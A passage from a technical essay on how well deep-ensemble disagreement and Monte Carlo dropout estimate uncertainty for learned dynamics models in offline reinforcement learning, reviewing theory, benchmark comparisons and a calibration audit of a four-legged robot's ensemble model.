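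The proof does not cover every ensemble. According to Young, an ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to the linear case, where leftover randomness determines the spread, and most practical ensembles lie between that case and the one in the proof, where disagreement vanishes. Training one model on logs from many different robots would bring it closer to the case in the proof.

### How networks extrapolate

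Researchers had already noticed that networks make confident predictions about inputs unlike their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is unavoidable for a large class of classifiers. A *ReLU network* is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and along the rest of the line each class's score changes at a constant rate. In almost every direction, one class's score rises faster than the others, so its lead grows without limit and its predicted probability approaches 1.

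Suppose three networks predict whether the robot will stay upright, and in some direction their scores in favor of "upright" rise by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per unit of distance. At a distance of 1, they give probabilities of 60%, 62% and 65%. At a distance of 20, all three give more than 99.9%, and their disagreement has nearly vanished. (If the scores of different members favored different outcomes, the members would instead become certain of opposite things.)

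Regression does not squeeze the scores into probabilities. If the same three numbers were predictions of how far something travels, they would be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at a distance of 1, and 8, 10 and 12 at a distance of 20. Far enough out, the gap between any two ReLU networks' predictions grows steadily unless their slopes are equal. This is an advantage for dynamics models, which usually do regression, but the gap may still grow more slowly than the error.

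The theorem by Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can grow without limit, and they note that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) later found a different pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted toward a single constant, close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input.

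Training tunes a network's weights to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's *biases*, constants that it adds regardless of the input. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced nearly the best constant prediction.

Since the best constant depends only on the recorded outcomes and the loss, it is the same for every member trained on the same data. Full reversion would therefore have these effects:

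| Task and training loss | Prediction far from the data | Disagreement | Uncertainty each member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Class frequencies in the data | Near zero | High if the classes are balanced |
| Regression, squared error | Average outcome | Near zero | None |
| Regression with a stated variance | Average outcome, with the variance of all outcomes | Near zero | High |

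Only the network trained on squared error gives no warning. Its prediction may still be harmless, depending on the average reward in its training data. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward of any given answer is −3.5, so a network that reverts to averages declines to answer. In a log of mostly successful walking, however, the average reward is positive, so a network that reverts to it would predict about the same reward for a fatal leap as for an ordinary step.

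Reversion is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues observed it in high-dimensional inputs such as images, but report that it fails for adversarial inputs, which are found by searching for inputs that fool the network. This exception matters for an agent that searches for actions with high predicted reward.

### Larger models

Larger networks usually predict better, but in an ensemble they may disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a simple case, in which several ensembles each average their members' predictions. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same value and so differ less. Kirsch trained 24 networks to classify small photographs and tested them on pictures of house numbers. When he grouped the networks into larger sub-ensembles, the groups disagreed less, and their disagreement became gradually less effective for detecting the unfamiliar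 pictures.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself act as an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as he widened the networks, on digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy barely changed. He also extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network, and these recovered much of the lost disagreement. He presents this as consistent with his explanation but not as proof.

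In the digit experiment, disagreement shrank sharply but became slightly better at separating digits from clothing. A penalty weight tuned on a small model could therefore be far too low for a larger one, even if the larger model's estimates ranked actions equally well. Larger models do not always rank inputs as well, however. Kirsch cites an earlier study which found that wider networks trained on small photographs were much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

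It is unclear whether disagreement must vanish as networks become infinitely wide. Kirsch writes that such networks all converge to the same function. The formula from Kobayashi and colleagues contradicts this for ordinary starting weights, since the random function f₀ remains in the prediction at any width. In their analysis, disagreement vanishes only if designers also remove f₀.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found similar agreement in networks that make predictions about connected points, such as traffic sensors along a road. Ensemble members converged to very similar functions and kept agreeing on shifted data, where their errors grew. On the traffic data, another type of model produced much higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty and also scored better.

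### Errors that members share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes. Suppose each member's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Suppose also that member i's error is s + dᵢ, where s is the same for every member and the dᵢ are independent. Then the shared error s has variance ρσ², and each dᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

The shared error s cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. With N members, therefore,

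expected variance across members = (1 − ρ)σ²

variance of the ensemble mean's error = (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)σ².

Averaging reduces the independent errors but leaves the shared error untouched. With σ = 1 and five members, the square roots of these two quantities are:

| Correlation ρ | Spread | Typical error of the mean | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
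| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The spread here uses a divisor of N − 1. Code that divides by N gives a value about 11% smaller for five members. At a correlation of 0.8, increasing the ensemble from five members to a hundred would reduce the error only from 0.92 to 0.90 and leave the expected spread at 0.45. The two-dimensional example above belongs in the bottom row. Its correlation is τ²/(τ² + α²), or 0.99, because every member lacks the same information about height.

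A larger penalty weight would compensate for the correlation if it were the same for every action, but it can easily be higher for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a familiar action has σ = 1 and ρ = 0, and an unfamiliar one has σ = 4 and ρ = 0.95. The spread is 1.00 for the familiar action and 0.89 for the unfamiliar one, while the typical errors of the mean are 0.45 and 3.92. Ranked by spread, the unfamiliar action appears slightly safer, although its error is almost nine times as large. Engineers cannot use the log to determine ρ for actions outside it.

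Ensemble members share errors because they have the same training data, architecture and missing inputs, and in some robot models they also share their early layers. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters, the members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for networks that imitate engineering simulations, warns that members that converge to highly correlated solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Designers therefore need to test whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

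### Why ensembles still do well in tests

Despite these weaknesses, ensembles have a surprisingly good record. The best-known comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They tested ensembles of ten networks against dropout and several other methods on images, text and advertising data, and distorted the test images in 16 ways at five levels of severity. Ensembles did best on most measures, and their lead generally grew with the distortion. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. However, a method that learns a distribution over each weight did better on handwritten digits, and dropout overtook ensembles on one measure on the advertising data once the shift was severe.

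Ovadia and colleagues also found that every method became less reliable as the data shifted, and that good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Later work has largely supported the use of ensembles in practice. *Lost in the Folds* (2026), a study of ensembles in medical imaging, describes them as often better calibrated than dropout and often better on unfamiliar data.

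These tests measured the ensemble's total uncertainty, however, which for classifiers combines disagreement among the members with each member's own uncertainty. A member is uncertain when its probabilities are close to even. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) measured the two separately in thirteen ensembles of five image classifiers. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for both kinds, differing by at most a few percentage points. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the individual members' probabilities.

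In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested whether disagreement between ensemble members can detect unfamiliar images. They trained five networks on 200 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and evaluated them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. They scored each detector by the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

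| Uncertainty estimate | Average score on nine sets |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 86.0% |
| Disagreement among five networks | 83.5% |
| Average entropy of five networks | 88.1% |
| Entropy of the five networks' average prediction | 88.2% |

Disagreement did worse than a single network, and adding it to the average entropy made almost no difference. On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, disagreement scored 82.0% and a single network scored 89.6%. Xia and Bouganis explain the ensemble's success by treating each member as an imperfect detector. The members miss different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes.

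Disagreement can also be low on unfamiliar images because members can disagree strongly only if each makes a confident prediction, and on most of these images each member's prediction was unsure. The exception was a set whose creators had chosen images that a trained network classified with confidence. On that set, disagreement was the best of the estimates built from the networks' probabilities. This is encouraging for a cautious agent, because its most dangerous actions are those that its model overrates with confidence.

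Abe and colleagues go further and argue that one larger network can match an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the size of their image networks and seen no improvement under medium or strong distortion. The two results are compatible, because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar data, and doubling a network's size may not make it perform as well as an ensemble on that data.

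All of these experiments used classifiers, so they don't show that disagreement is useless for dynamics models. A regression network trained on squared error doesn't output probabilities, so disagreement may be the only warning available. But the good record of ensembles in classification is little evidence that a penalty based on disagreement alone is reliable.

The regression tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also support keeping both parts. On Boston house prices, the spread of five networks trained on squared error had a negative log-likelihood of 17.28 (lower is better), compared with 2.55 for a single network that predicted its own variance and 2.41 for five such networks combined. Combining networks added little on this familiar data, but in a separate test with 20 noisy points from y = x³, it helped most at inputs far from the data.

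## Why dropout is a weak detector of unfamiliar inputs

Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute as training one. Monte Carlo dropout adds almost no training compute, because engineers already use dropout to keep networks from memorizing their data. For each training example, a random *mask* switches off each unit with probability p, the dropout rate. After training, engineers normally use the whole network. In Monte Carlo dropout, they instead run each input through the network several times with different random masks, then use the average output as the prediction and the variance of the outputs as the epistemic uncertainty.

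### Why the spread might be a posterior

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) justified this procedure theoretically using variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the closest match from a family of simpler distributions. Each distribution in their family consists of one fixed set of weights with units switched off at random.

The closest match is the distribution that minimizes the average loss over random masks plus a term that keeps the distribution near the prior. Replacing the average with one random mask per example, and the other term with a penalty on large weights (*weight decay*), gives the ordinary loss for dropout training. A network trained this way therefore already contains the best match in the family, and the spread across masks approximates the posterior's spread. The posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, which stacks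 several *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that assign probabilities directly to functions.

Gal and Ghahramani trained dropout networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions past the end of the data. The spread of the predictions grew with distance for a ReLU network but stayed bounded for a network with a different activation function. On ten standard regression datasets, dropout assigned a higher likelihood to the true outcomes than two rival approximations did. But those test examples came from random splits of the same data, and the variance included a noise constant tuned on held-out examples, so the results are weak evidence of how dropout handles unfamiliar inputs.

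Even the best approximation in the family may be far from the posterior. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) separate two requirements: the family must contain a good approximation, and training must find it.

### The spread of a single layer

The variance has a simple formula for one linear layer with weights wᵢ and inputs xᵢ. Let zᵢ be 1 if input i is on, with probability 1 − p, and 0 if it is off. Standard code divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p to keep the average output the same, so the output is

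Σ wᵢxᵢzᵢ/(1 − p).

Each zᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and the masks are independent, so the output's variance is

p/(1 − p) · Σ (wᵢxᵢ)².

With a dropout rate of p = 0.5, a single weight of 2 and an input of 1, the output is 4 half the time and 0 the other half, so its standard deviation is 2. That figure is the same whether the training set had ten examples or ten million. By comparison, with a vague prior and noise of standard deviation 1 in each recorded outcome, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.32 after ten examples and 0.0003 after ten million.

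The formula also explains why the dropout rate, p, changes the size of the estimate. If the weights stayed the same, raising p from 0.1 to 0.8 would multiply the spread by six. In Zymla and colleagues' robot model, a deep network, the spread grew by a factor of about 4.6.

The dropout spread also responds to the wrong inputs. Suppose a network is trained with dropout on the earlier log, whose only example has forward speed 1 and leap height 0, and ends up with a weight of 2 on speed. Height is always zero in the log, so the data never affect its weight, and weight decay shrinks that weight to zero. The table compares the dropout spread at p = 0.5 with the spreads of the earlier posterior, which had a prior standard deviation of 1, and the earlier ensemble, which had a starting standard deviation of 0.1.

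| Input (speed, height) | Posterior standard deviation | Ensemble spread | Dropout spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the log | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (5, 0), faster | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| (1, 3), a leap | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |

The ensemble ranks the three inputs correctly. Dropout gives the leap the same uncertainty as the logged step, and it gives the faster step the most uncertainty even though the data fully determine that step's outcome. Changing the dropout rate p multiplies all three dropout estimates by the same factor, so it can't correct their order.

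Part of this carries over to deep networks. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that copying every example in a dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, for any architecture. The paper calls the result "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of copies. Foong and colleagues add that the related claim for linear models, that uncertainty does not shrink with more data, assumes a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay. The Bayesian argument requires weaker weight decay for larger datasets. In the one-weight example, however, weaker decay would only let the weight grow, which would increase the spread.

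A deep network does not necessarily share a single linear layer's ranking failure. With squared error, the average loss over dropout masks equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance across masks, so training penalizes variance at logged inputs. A linear layer can do little to reduce variance there without also reducing it elsewhere. A deep network can learn hidden units that make the variance small near the data and larger elsewhere, although the loss does not reward large variance elsewhere.

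### Between two familiar regions

Foong and colleagues proved that if a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout isn't applied to its inputs, the variance of its output is a *convex* function of the input. This means that between any two inputs, the variance can't rise above the straight line joining its values at those inputs. The variance is convex because it is a constant plus a sum of the hidden units' squared values, each multiplied by a positive number. The square of a ReLU unit's value is a convex function of the input, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

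On a straight line between two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. In the earlier example of a log with a slow walk and a fast run, suppose the dropout spread is 0.1 at a slow step and 0.2 at a fast one. The spread between them is then at most 0.2, so the penalty for an untested gait halfway between would be no higher than the penalty for running. A policy that starts from the slow gait and improves toward the fast one could pass through this gap without ever facing a higher penalty than running does. Madras and colleagues found that ensembles also tend to agree too much in such gaps, but no theorem implies that they must.

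Dropout's weakness comes from the family of distributions it can represent, so a better optimizer or prior cannot remove it. Foong and colleagues trained a dropout network with 50 hidden units directly to match a variance curve with a bump in the middle, but the variance it produced was almost constant. They also computed close approximations to the exact posterior for data in two clusters. These approximations were much more uncertain between the clusters than near them, while dropout was as confident between the clusters as it was at the data.

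Foong and colleagues proved that dropout networks with two hidden layers are flexible enough to match any continuous prediction and any continuous variance at the same time, as closely as desired, over a bounded region. This holds at any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1, but not if dropout also applies to the inputs. In that case, suppose two actions differ in a single input and their predicted values differ by Δ. With probability p, dropout removes that input and the network gives both actions the same output, so the spread for at least one of them must be at least Δ√p/2. With p = 0.1 and a difference of 10, that is about 1.6, even if both actions are thoroughly familiar.

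The theorem for two layers shows that a good setting exists, but training may not find it. When Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks on the same two clusters, the spread of dropout's predictions in the gap between the clusters was often about a tenth of the correct size, and adding layers did not help. When they started networks from settings with high uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

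Most agents have many more than two inputs, and Foong and colleagues acknowledge that in high dimensions few points may lie between others. They tested the practical effect on naval propulsion data with 14 inputs, which they picked because they had seen these methods fail on it. They started each model with five examples, then added the example with the highest predicted variance, 50 times. A Gaussian process reached an error of 0.04 this way, against 0.12 with random selection. A dropout network with one hidden layer reached 0.69, against 0.22 with random selection. With two to four hidden layers, dropout did about as well as random selection. Dropout had missed whole clusters of data because its uncertainty stayed high at clusters it had already sampled heavily.

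### The dispute over the Bayesian reading

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the theory itself. With P weights that can each be on or off, dropout gives nonzero probability to at most 2ᴾ models. When they fitted a ten-weight model to data from a known function, none of the 1,024 candidates was the true function. The candidates also form many separate peaks of probability, even when the exact posterior has only one, because each peak is the same set of weights with some replaced by zero.

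Le Folgoc and colleagues object that dropout gives the true model zero probability. This is a weak objection by itself, because a deep ensemble also consists of a few specific models and almost certainly excludes the true one. Their objection that the data never update the probabilities of dropout's masks matters more for an uncertainty penalty. Dropout fits the weights to the data but draws the masks at a rate the user chose, often for accuracy. They therefore see dropout as a change to the original model, with a new prior that favors zeros.

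Defenders of dropout propose learning the rate. *Concrete Dropout* (2017), which Gal co-wrote, replaces the on-off masks with a smooth approximation so that training can adjust the rate, and reports better calibration. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests tuning the rate on a separate calibration set when the uncertainty is too small. In the one-weight example, a tuned rate could match the posterior. If the weight stayed at 2, the matching rate would be about one in 41 after ten examples and one in 40 million after ten million.

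But a layer uses one dropout rate for all its inputs, regardless of how much data there are about each. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) make this criticism of *Concrete Dropout*, which learns one rate per layer instead of a separate uncertainty for each weight, in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*. They also argue that recalibrating the outputs afterward cannot make the family of distributions more expressive. Tuning therefore works well for correcting the scale of the uncertainty estimates, but it is doubtful that it can correct how they rank inputs.

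### Down-weighting unfamiliar actions

Dropout can still be useful to an offline agent, as Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, UWAC, has no dynamics model and trains its value function on targets of the form r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action the policy would choose next. If a′ is unfamiliar, the target may be far too high.

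UWAC computes the target with 100 dropout masks and multiplies the squared error of the update by a constant, β, divided by the variance of the results. A target with four times the variance counts a quarter as much. The policy's updates get a similar weight. Unlike a subtracted penalty, this weighting doesn't lower an overrated action's value, but it does reduce the action's influence on learning. Wu and colleagues built UWAC on BEAR, an earlier algorithm that already keeps the policy close to the logged actions.

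They first checked whether the variance detects unfamiliar inputs. In a simulated moon lander, they deleted all data from one half of the space, and the variance was higher there. The deleted half lay beyond the remaining data rather than between two covered regions, so this result is consistent with the convexity theorem. For a simulated walker, they compared logged actions with random actions in the same states, and the random action had the higher variance in 84.5% of pairs. They point out that many of the random actions were familiar, which lowers the score. But random actions are an easier test than actions selected for high predicted value.

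The policies often improved a great deal. Scores below are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

| Task and data | BEAR | UWAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, half mediocre and half expert data | 53.4 | 127.4 |
| Walker, half mediocre and half expert data | 40.1 | 99.7 |
| Cheetah, random data | 25.1 | 14.5 |
| Robot hand twirling a pen, human demonstrations | −1.0 | 65.0 |
| Robot hand opening a door, human demonstrations | −0.3 | 10.7 |

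On the hand tasks, BEAR's value estimates often exploded early in training and its performance collapsed, while UWAC's estimates stayed reasonable. However, MOPO beat UWAC on all three datasets recorded while a policy was still learning, which contain more varied behavior.

Adding dropout without the weighting did worse than BEAR, so the gains came from the weighting. It is less clear that the weights needed to be accurate, because performance on the hand tasks was very similar when Wu and colleagues replaced dropout with an ensemble of value functions. The largest gains came on data from two different policies. Such data could easily have a gap in coverage, but BEAR's constraint may have kept the learned policy out of it, and an agent that relied on dropout alone would not have that constraint.

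### Recent comparisons with ensembles

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested networks with two hidden layers, for which the convexity theorem no longer applies. They fitted curves to data with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty estimates from a Gaussian process and a more exact Bayesian network increased in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant. In a two-dimensional version, dropout's predictions had large errors inside an unsampled circle, but their variance was the same there as elsewhere.

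Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts restored some of the missing uncertainty. Ensembles without dropout came still closer to the shape of the Bayesian models' uncertainty, so the useful signal came from the ensemble. The test problems were small, and Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting dropout entirely.

Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, compared dropout with an ensemble of 40 networks on a formula from fluid dynamics, training on one part of the input space and testing on all of it. In two tests, their miscalibration score (zero is perfect) was 0.485 and 0.439 for dropout and 0.138 and 0.116 for the ensemble. Dropout was at a disadvantage because they used a rate of only 0.1%. By the single-layer formula, a rate of 10% would give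 a spread about ten times larger with the same weights. However, the low rate does not explain a difference in how the methods ranked inputs. In one test, the error did not peak at the point farthest from the data, and the ensemble's uncertainty followed the error better than dropout's, which rose with distance.

Dropout has also done well in some studies. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain signals, it detected unfamiliar inputs better than deep ensembles and every other method tested. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used dropout with learned rates to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. The uncertainty bands contained the true result in all five held-out simulations, although an ensemble of ten networks predicted the deformation more accurately. The paper calls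 the bands conservative, and wider bands are more likely to contain the true result. It argues for dropout only on smooth problems with few design variables, which are unlike a robot's contact with the ground.

These results show that neither method is always better. For learned dynamics, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favors ensembles because they generalize better, but notes that their uncertainty estimates rarely match those of a Gaussian process. Its experiments used five to ten networks, and larger ensembles did not improve results appreciably.

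## How well disagreement tracks the errors of learned dynamics models

Models of walking robots often predict a short list of physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images. If the robot is simulated, researchers can test an uncertainty estimate directly, because the simulator can compute the true next state for almost any state and action in the model's rollouts. Lu and colleagues used this method in 2021 to compare the uncertainty heuristics behind MOPO, MOReL and similar algorithms, and their results are still a useful baseline.

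### Replaying a policy's mistakes in the simulator

They studied two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the *transfer* test, they trained an ensemble on data recorded by one policy and tested it on data from other policies, ranging from random to expert. For every transition, they compared the uncertainty estimate with the squared error of the predicted next state.

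The policies that recorded those data were not trained in the model, so they had no tendency to exploit its errors. For the *replay* test, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model with no penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model and recorded the uncertainty estimate at each step. Then they loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to find out what would actually have happened next. The table gives the Spearman correlations between estimate and error, averaged over datasets.

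| Heuristic | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

If uncertainty estimates and errors are related like two correlated normal variables, the larger of two errors has the higher estimate about 81% of the time at a correlation of 0.82 and about 72% of the time at 0.61. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

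Lu and colleagues conclude from the drop on HalfCheetah that penalties need to get better at detecting the errors that model-based training produces. Hopper showed no such drop, so exploitation does not always worsen the ranking. But the replay test is also easier than real use in one way, because its policies were trained without a penalty. Their training favored actions with overestimated rewards, but not actions with underestimated uncertainty. Training on the penalized reward favors both.

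The choice of heuristic can matter a great deal, and a penalty computed from an ensemble is not necessarily informative. Two other heuristics, which compare the networks' whole predicted distributions, had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.03 in the HalfCheetah transfer test.

Because errors in these rollouts came in spikes, Lu and colleagues also tested how well each heuristic detected the worst steps. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a random step from the worst 1% than for a random other step 93% of the time. But the worst steps are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are worst steps. Averaged over different detection thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps belonged to the worst 1%, though some of the others were presumably just outside it. An agent that ended its rollouts at every flagged step would lose a lot of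 usable experience.

### Error or distance from the data

A penalty could respond to the model's error or just to how much an action differs from the logged data. Lu and colleagues measured this difference as the distance from each imagined state and action to the nearest pair in the training data. The ensemble standard deviation scored 90% at detecting the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors and 79% at detecting the 10% farthest from the data.

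A model's error does not always increase with distance from its training data. In one Hopper rollout, the model made a large error at a state and action that closely resembled its training data, but predicted accurately at others that were less similar.

An agent meant to improve on the behavior in its log benefits from a penalty that tracks the model's error. MOPO's cheetah could learn to jump from data about running, but only because the penalty left it some freedom to take unfamiliar actions. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may succeed because of such experience, which lies outside the data but still has accurate dynamics.

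The advantage depends on the model being accurate there, which a low uncertainty estimate cannot establish. Lu and colleagues point to *feature collapse*, in which a network's internal layers give very different inputs nearly the same representation. If every network in an ensemble represents a leap in nearly the same way as a brisk step, their predictions for the leap will agree whether or not they are correct.

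Distance from the data is also a safer basis for the penalty than disagreement when the harm involves a variable the model doesn't predict. Suppose an untried gait would overheat a motor, and the model predicts joint angles but not temperatures. The networks could all predict the angles accurately, so a penalty based on their disagreement would be low. If the operators who recorded the data had avoided such gaits for good reason, a penalty on distance would preserve some of their caution.

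### Tasks far from the recorded behavior

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found in *COMBO* that MOPO's uncertainty heuristic, the maximum predicted variance, predicted the model's true error poorly on two tasks. One was MOPO's jumping-cheetah task. The other was similar, and used data from a four-legged "ant" learning to run to teach it to run at an angle of 30 degrees. They rescaled the heuristic and the true error to lie between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line relating the two.

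COMBO uses no uncertainty estimate. It lowers the estimated values of states and actions in rollouts generated by the learned model and raises the values of those in the logged data. On the jumping task, COMBO scored 5,309 and MOPO scored 4,017. On the ant task, COMBO scored 2,777 and MOPO scored 2,531.

These results are weak evidence about disagreement, because MOPO's heuristic doesn't include it. A straight-line fit is also a stricter test than ranking, because an estimate can rank errors perfectly and still fit a line poorly. It is also unclear whether a better estimate would have helped. In the original MOPO experiments, even a penalty based on the *true* prediction error did not improve on the heuristic in the jumping task. COMBO's lead on that task therefore probably came at least partly from something other than flaws in MOPO's uncertainty estimate.

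Lu and colleagues nearly doubled MOPO's average score on twelve standard datasets, from 34 to 65, by searching over its settings automatically. The new score was about the same as COMBO's, but their search tested policies in the simulator, while COMBO's settings were chosen without such tests.

### An audit of a four-legged robot's model

Correlations don't depend on scale, so Lu and colleagues' results don show whether the estimates were the right size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured both ranking and scale for Li and colleagues' released model of the ANYmal D, the robot that collided with things at low penalty weights and stood still at high ones.

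The released data consist of 10,000 time steps of walking on flat ground, in ten episodes of 20 seconds each. Singh cut them into 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps. In each stretch, the model received the first 32 true states and forecast the remaining 368 from its own predictions and the recorded actions. Singh compared these forecasts with the recording across 45 physical quantities. Li and colleagues train policies on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

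No file lists the released model's training data, so that data may include these stretches. Singh therefore also trained his own models, holding out two episodes at a time until he had tested on every episode. He trained these models on about 0.13% as much data as the original method uses.

The released model's disagreement ranked its errors well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over the first 100 steps. Errors tend to grow during a rollout, so the number of elapsed steps would also correlate with them, but disagreement ranked them better. The same was true of Singh's own models on episodes not used to train them. In 100-step forecasts from the released model, disagreement also tracked errors better than the size of the predicted movement, which requires no extra computation.

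Disagreement was better at identifying which rollouts had large errors than at identifying when those errors occurred. Over the full 368 steps, the ordinary correlation between each rollout's average disagreement and its average error was 0.88. After Singh removed the differences between rollouts and the general growth of error over time, the correlation was 0.42. The lower correlation also matters because an uncertainty penalty applies to individual steps.

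The 0.90 is not comparable with the 0.61 from HalfCheetah's replay test because it came from an easier test. The recorded actions in the easier test all came from one walking policy, and none had been picked by an optimizer for being overrated by the model.

### How far the scale was off

Over the same 100 steps, one-sigma coverage was 4.6%, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. Coverage was only 16% even one step ahead, when the model starts from a true state and no error has built up. The disagreement would have had to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68% at one step, the same factor as in the earlier example, where a penalty of 1.97 should have been 13. The factor needed rose to 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. The failure was not confined to a few of the 45 quantities.

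Singh's own ensembles of the same design were also too confident, but less so. On two unseen episodes, they needed a correction factor of 2.6 at one step and 13 over 100 steps. The released model's exact numbers may therefore not carry over to other models.

For a penalty like MOPO's, the one-step figure matters more than the 4.6%, because the penalty should cover the error each step adds, not all the error accumulated since the rollout began. The 4.6% is relevant to Li and colleagues' separate claim that their method propagates uncertainty effectively over long horizons.

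### The shared trunk

The five members of the released ensemble share a *trunk*, a recurrent network that condenses the recent states and actions into a list of numbers. Each member adds only a small output network, or *head*, so about 89% of its parameters are identical to every other member's. If the trunk loses some detail, such as a slight slip of one foot, all five heads lack it, and their disagreement cannot reflect it. Sharing a trunk raises the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for shared errors.

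To estimate the effect of sharing a trunk, Singh trained five complete networks separately and compared them with his shared-trunk ensembles on the same two unseen episodes. Separate training raised coverage from 36% to 50% at one step and from 8% to 15% over 100 steps. It also halved the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps, with about 70% of that improvement coming from a larger spread and the rest from better predictions. Across all ten episodes, the ratio improved by a factor of 1.8.

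The shared trunk may not explain the whole difference, because the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total and saw the data in different orders. When the separate networks were shrunk to the same total size, the measured gain was still 1.8 times, but the comparison had too few test stretches to confirm it. Even the full-sized separate networks were overconfident at one step.

### The average fed back to every member

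The released evaluation code averages the five members' predictions at each step and uses the average as the starting state for all five at the next step. Differences between their predictions therefore can't accumulate from step to step.

Suppose three ensemble members predict that a robot moves forward by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 centimeters per step, while it actually moves by 1.2. After one step, the average prediction is off by 0.2 centimeters and the spread is about 0.08. If the members restart from the average at each step, the error after 100 steps is 20 centimeters but the spread is still about 0.08. If each member continues from its own last prediction, they reach 90, 100 and 110 centimeters, with a spread of about 8. The error is then about 2.5 times the spread, the same ratio as after one step.

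When Singh rolled out each member of the released model separately, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. His own shared-trunk ensembles reached 42% on unseen episodes with separate rollouts, and ensembles of three separate networks reached 48%. Five separate networks reached 60%, but he tested them on only four stretches from two episodes.

This flaw may not affect policy training, where the released code generates rollouts by assigning one ensemble member to each simulated robot instead of averaging across members. Singh didn't test that procedure.

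### A loss that favors zero variance

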